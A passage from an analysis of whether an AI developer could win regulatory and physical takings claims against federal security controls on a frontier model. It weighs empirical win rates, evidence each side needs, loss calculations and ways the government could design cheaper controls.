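The 1.6 percent figure probably understates an owner's chances under the total-wipeout rule. Courts often cite *Lucas* in passing, and Brown and Merriam's sample includes cases in which nobody seriously claimed a total loss. Only 23 of Owen's 472 cases turned on *Lucas* or *Penn Central*. If the four owner wins were all among those 23, owners won about 17 percent of them.

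These rates don't measure the chance that a strong claim will succeed. *Daunting*, a blog post about Thrasher's study, takes the low rate as a sign that courts favor the government, but the rate could also be low because owners bring many weak cases. Owen points out that his data cannot show how many people never sued because the law looked unfavorable, or how often officials changed a plan to avoid a claim.

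Krier and Sterk found that a fall in value is almost never enough by itself, and that successful claims usually involve interference with an existing use. On that pattern, a developer has a better claim if it is ordered to withdraw a model already on sale than if it is made to delay one it has not released. Blevins found no owner who won when the court relied on economic impact alone. Several owners who did win had persuaded the court that they carried a disproportionate burden.

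Physical takings claims succeed far more often. The largest group of cases in Owen's study involved old railroad lines that became public trails on land where the railroad had only a right of way. Owners had won 80 of those 108 cases, with 14 unresolved. This difference supports suing over the reserved compute first. But all the compensation in Owen's study, which covered 15 years of federal cases, came to about $453 million, and the $20 billion claim for compute would be about 44 times that. Only three cases involved a Fortune 1000 company.

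The developer's $100 billion claim under *Penn Central* seems to have well below a one-in-ten chance of success. The developer might sue anyway, since even a 5 percent chance of $100 billion is worth $5 billion before legal costs.

### Why land-use cases may mislead

Most of the state cases concern zoning, building permits and rent control, which differ from federal security measures in ways that could help either side. For example, a zoning rule usually binds a whole neighborhood, while a security order may name a single AI company, so the low success rate of zoning challenges may understate that company's chances.

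A security justification usually helps the government, however, because a judge may accept an intelligence assessment more readily than a town's traffic study. The developer may not even see the evidence. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a contract dispute about a stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court gave neither side relief because a full trial would have exposed military secrets. If a court did the same in a takings case, the company would get no compensation.

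State courts are also an unreliable guide to federal law. Krier and Sterk concluded that these courts regularly ignore what the Supreme Court has said about takings, and are most likely to find a taking when the responsible officials do not answer to voters. A local jury may decide parts of a case like *Del Monte Dunes*, but a judge decides every issue in the Claims Court. Land can also be valued from comparable sales nearby, but nobody regularly buys and sells frontier models.

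Even the federal figures provide little information about AI, because none of Owen's named categories covers export controls or bans on software. The closest may be intellectual property, where owners lost all 12 cases.

### What each side has to prove

| Issue | Developer's evidence | Government's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Title to chips, leases of specific machines, records of how it kept its weights secret | Cloud contracts for unspecified capacity, customers who could cancel at any time |
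| Compulsion | The written order, or dated notes of a threat and who made it | Messages in which the company proposed or welcomed the measure |
| Loss | Valuations of the model and the company with and without each measure | Sales that moved to older models, rivals' releases, benefits the company received |
| Expectations | Board papers from when it decided to train the model | Earlier orders, risk warnings, executives' testimony |
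| Character of the action | Similar models still on sale, federal requests for stock or free use | Test results, other companies under the same rule |
| Finality | License applications and refusals | Exemptions the company never sought |

A developer that measures its loss against the value of its newest model should count only the controls that reduce that model's value. The delay and the ban on foreign sales together cost $88 billion, which is 63 percent of the model's $140 billion value and 22 percent of the company's. The directors and the reserved compute reduce the value of the company, not of the model. Dividing the whole $120 billion loss by the model's value gives 86 percent, which looks strong enough to win but overstates the loss to the model. The developer should present both the 63 percent and the 22 percent figures, because the court may treat the company as the unit of property,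 and a claim that relies only on the model would then fail.

Treating a request as an order is just as damaging. If the release delay began with a call from the White House and the developer agreed to it, the $16 billion probably doesn't count, which leaves $84 billion, or 21 percent. A federal appeals court decided *Banks v. Charter Township of Bloomfield* in April 2026, and the headline of a post about the case in the Open Legal Blog Archive states that a regulatory taking requires a regulation. The decision is unpublished and does not bind the Claims Court, but the government would make the same argument about an informal request.

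The government can make the opposite mistake by calling a measure voluntary while its officials threaten the company in writing. It may also rely too heavily on the company's size. The developer would still be worth $280 billion after all four measures, but that is no defense to the claim for the chips.

### Designing controls that cost less

The government can reduce its risk of liability most reliably by paying the market rate for the 285,000 chips. It still spends about $20 billion, but it avoids the interest and legal fees that an owner who wins in court can recover. It could also replace the reservation with a right to buy computing time ahead of other customers, and pay only for what it needs.

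Exemptions reduce both the loss and the chance that a court will see the order as arbitrary, but only if the agency answers applications for them. Suppose the Commerce Department lets the developer sell to vetted customers in allied countries, which restores half the value lost to the ban on foreign sales. That loss falls from $72 billion to $36 billion, and the total under *Penn Central* falls from $100 billion to $64 billion, or 16 percent of the company's value.

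An end date helps the government because a court is likely to compare a temporary loss with the property's value over its whole life. It helps less if officials keep renewing the order. Five successive 90-day delays last about 15 months, which could be most of a frontier model's commercial life. The developer would ask the court to judge them as one restriction. Officials can answer that argument better if they retest the model before each renewal and record why the danger remains.

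General rules spread the burden and give later investors notice. But a general rule may reach developers whose models pose little risk, and if it requires all of them to hand over chips, the government will owe each one compensation.
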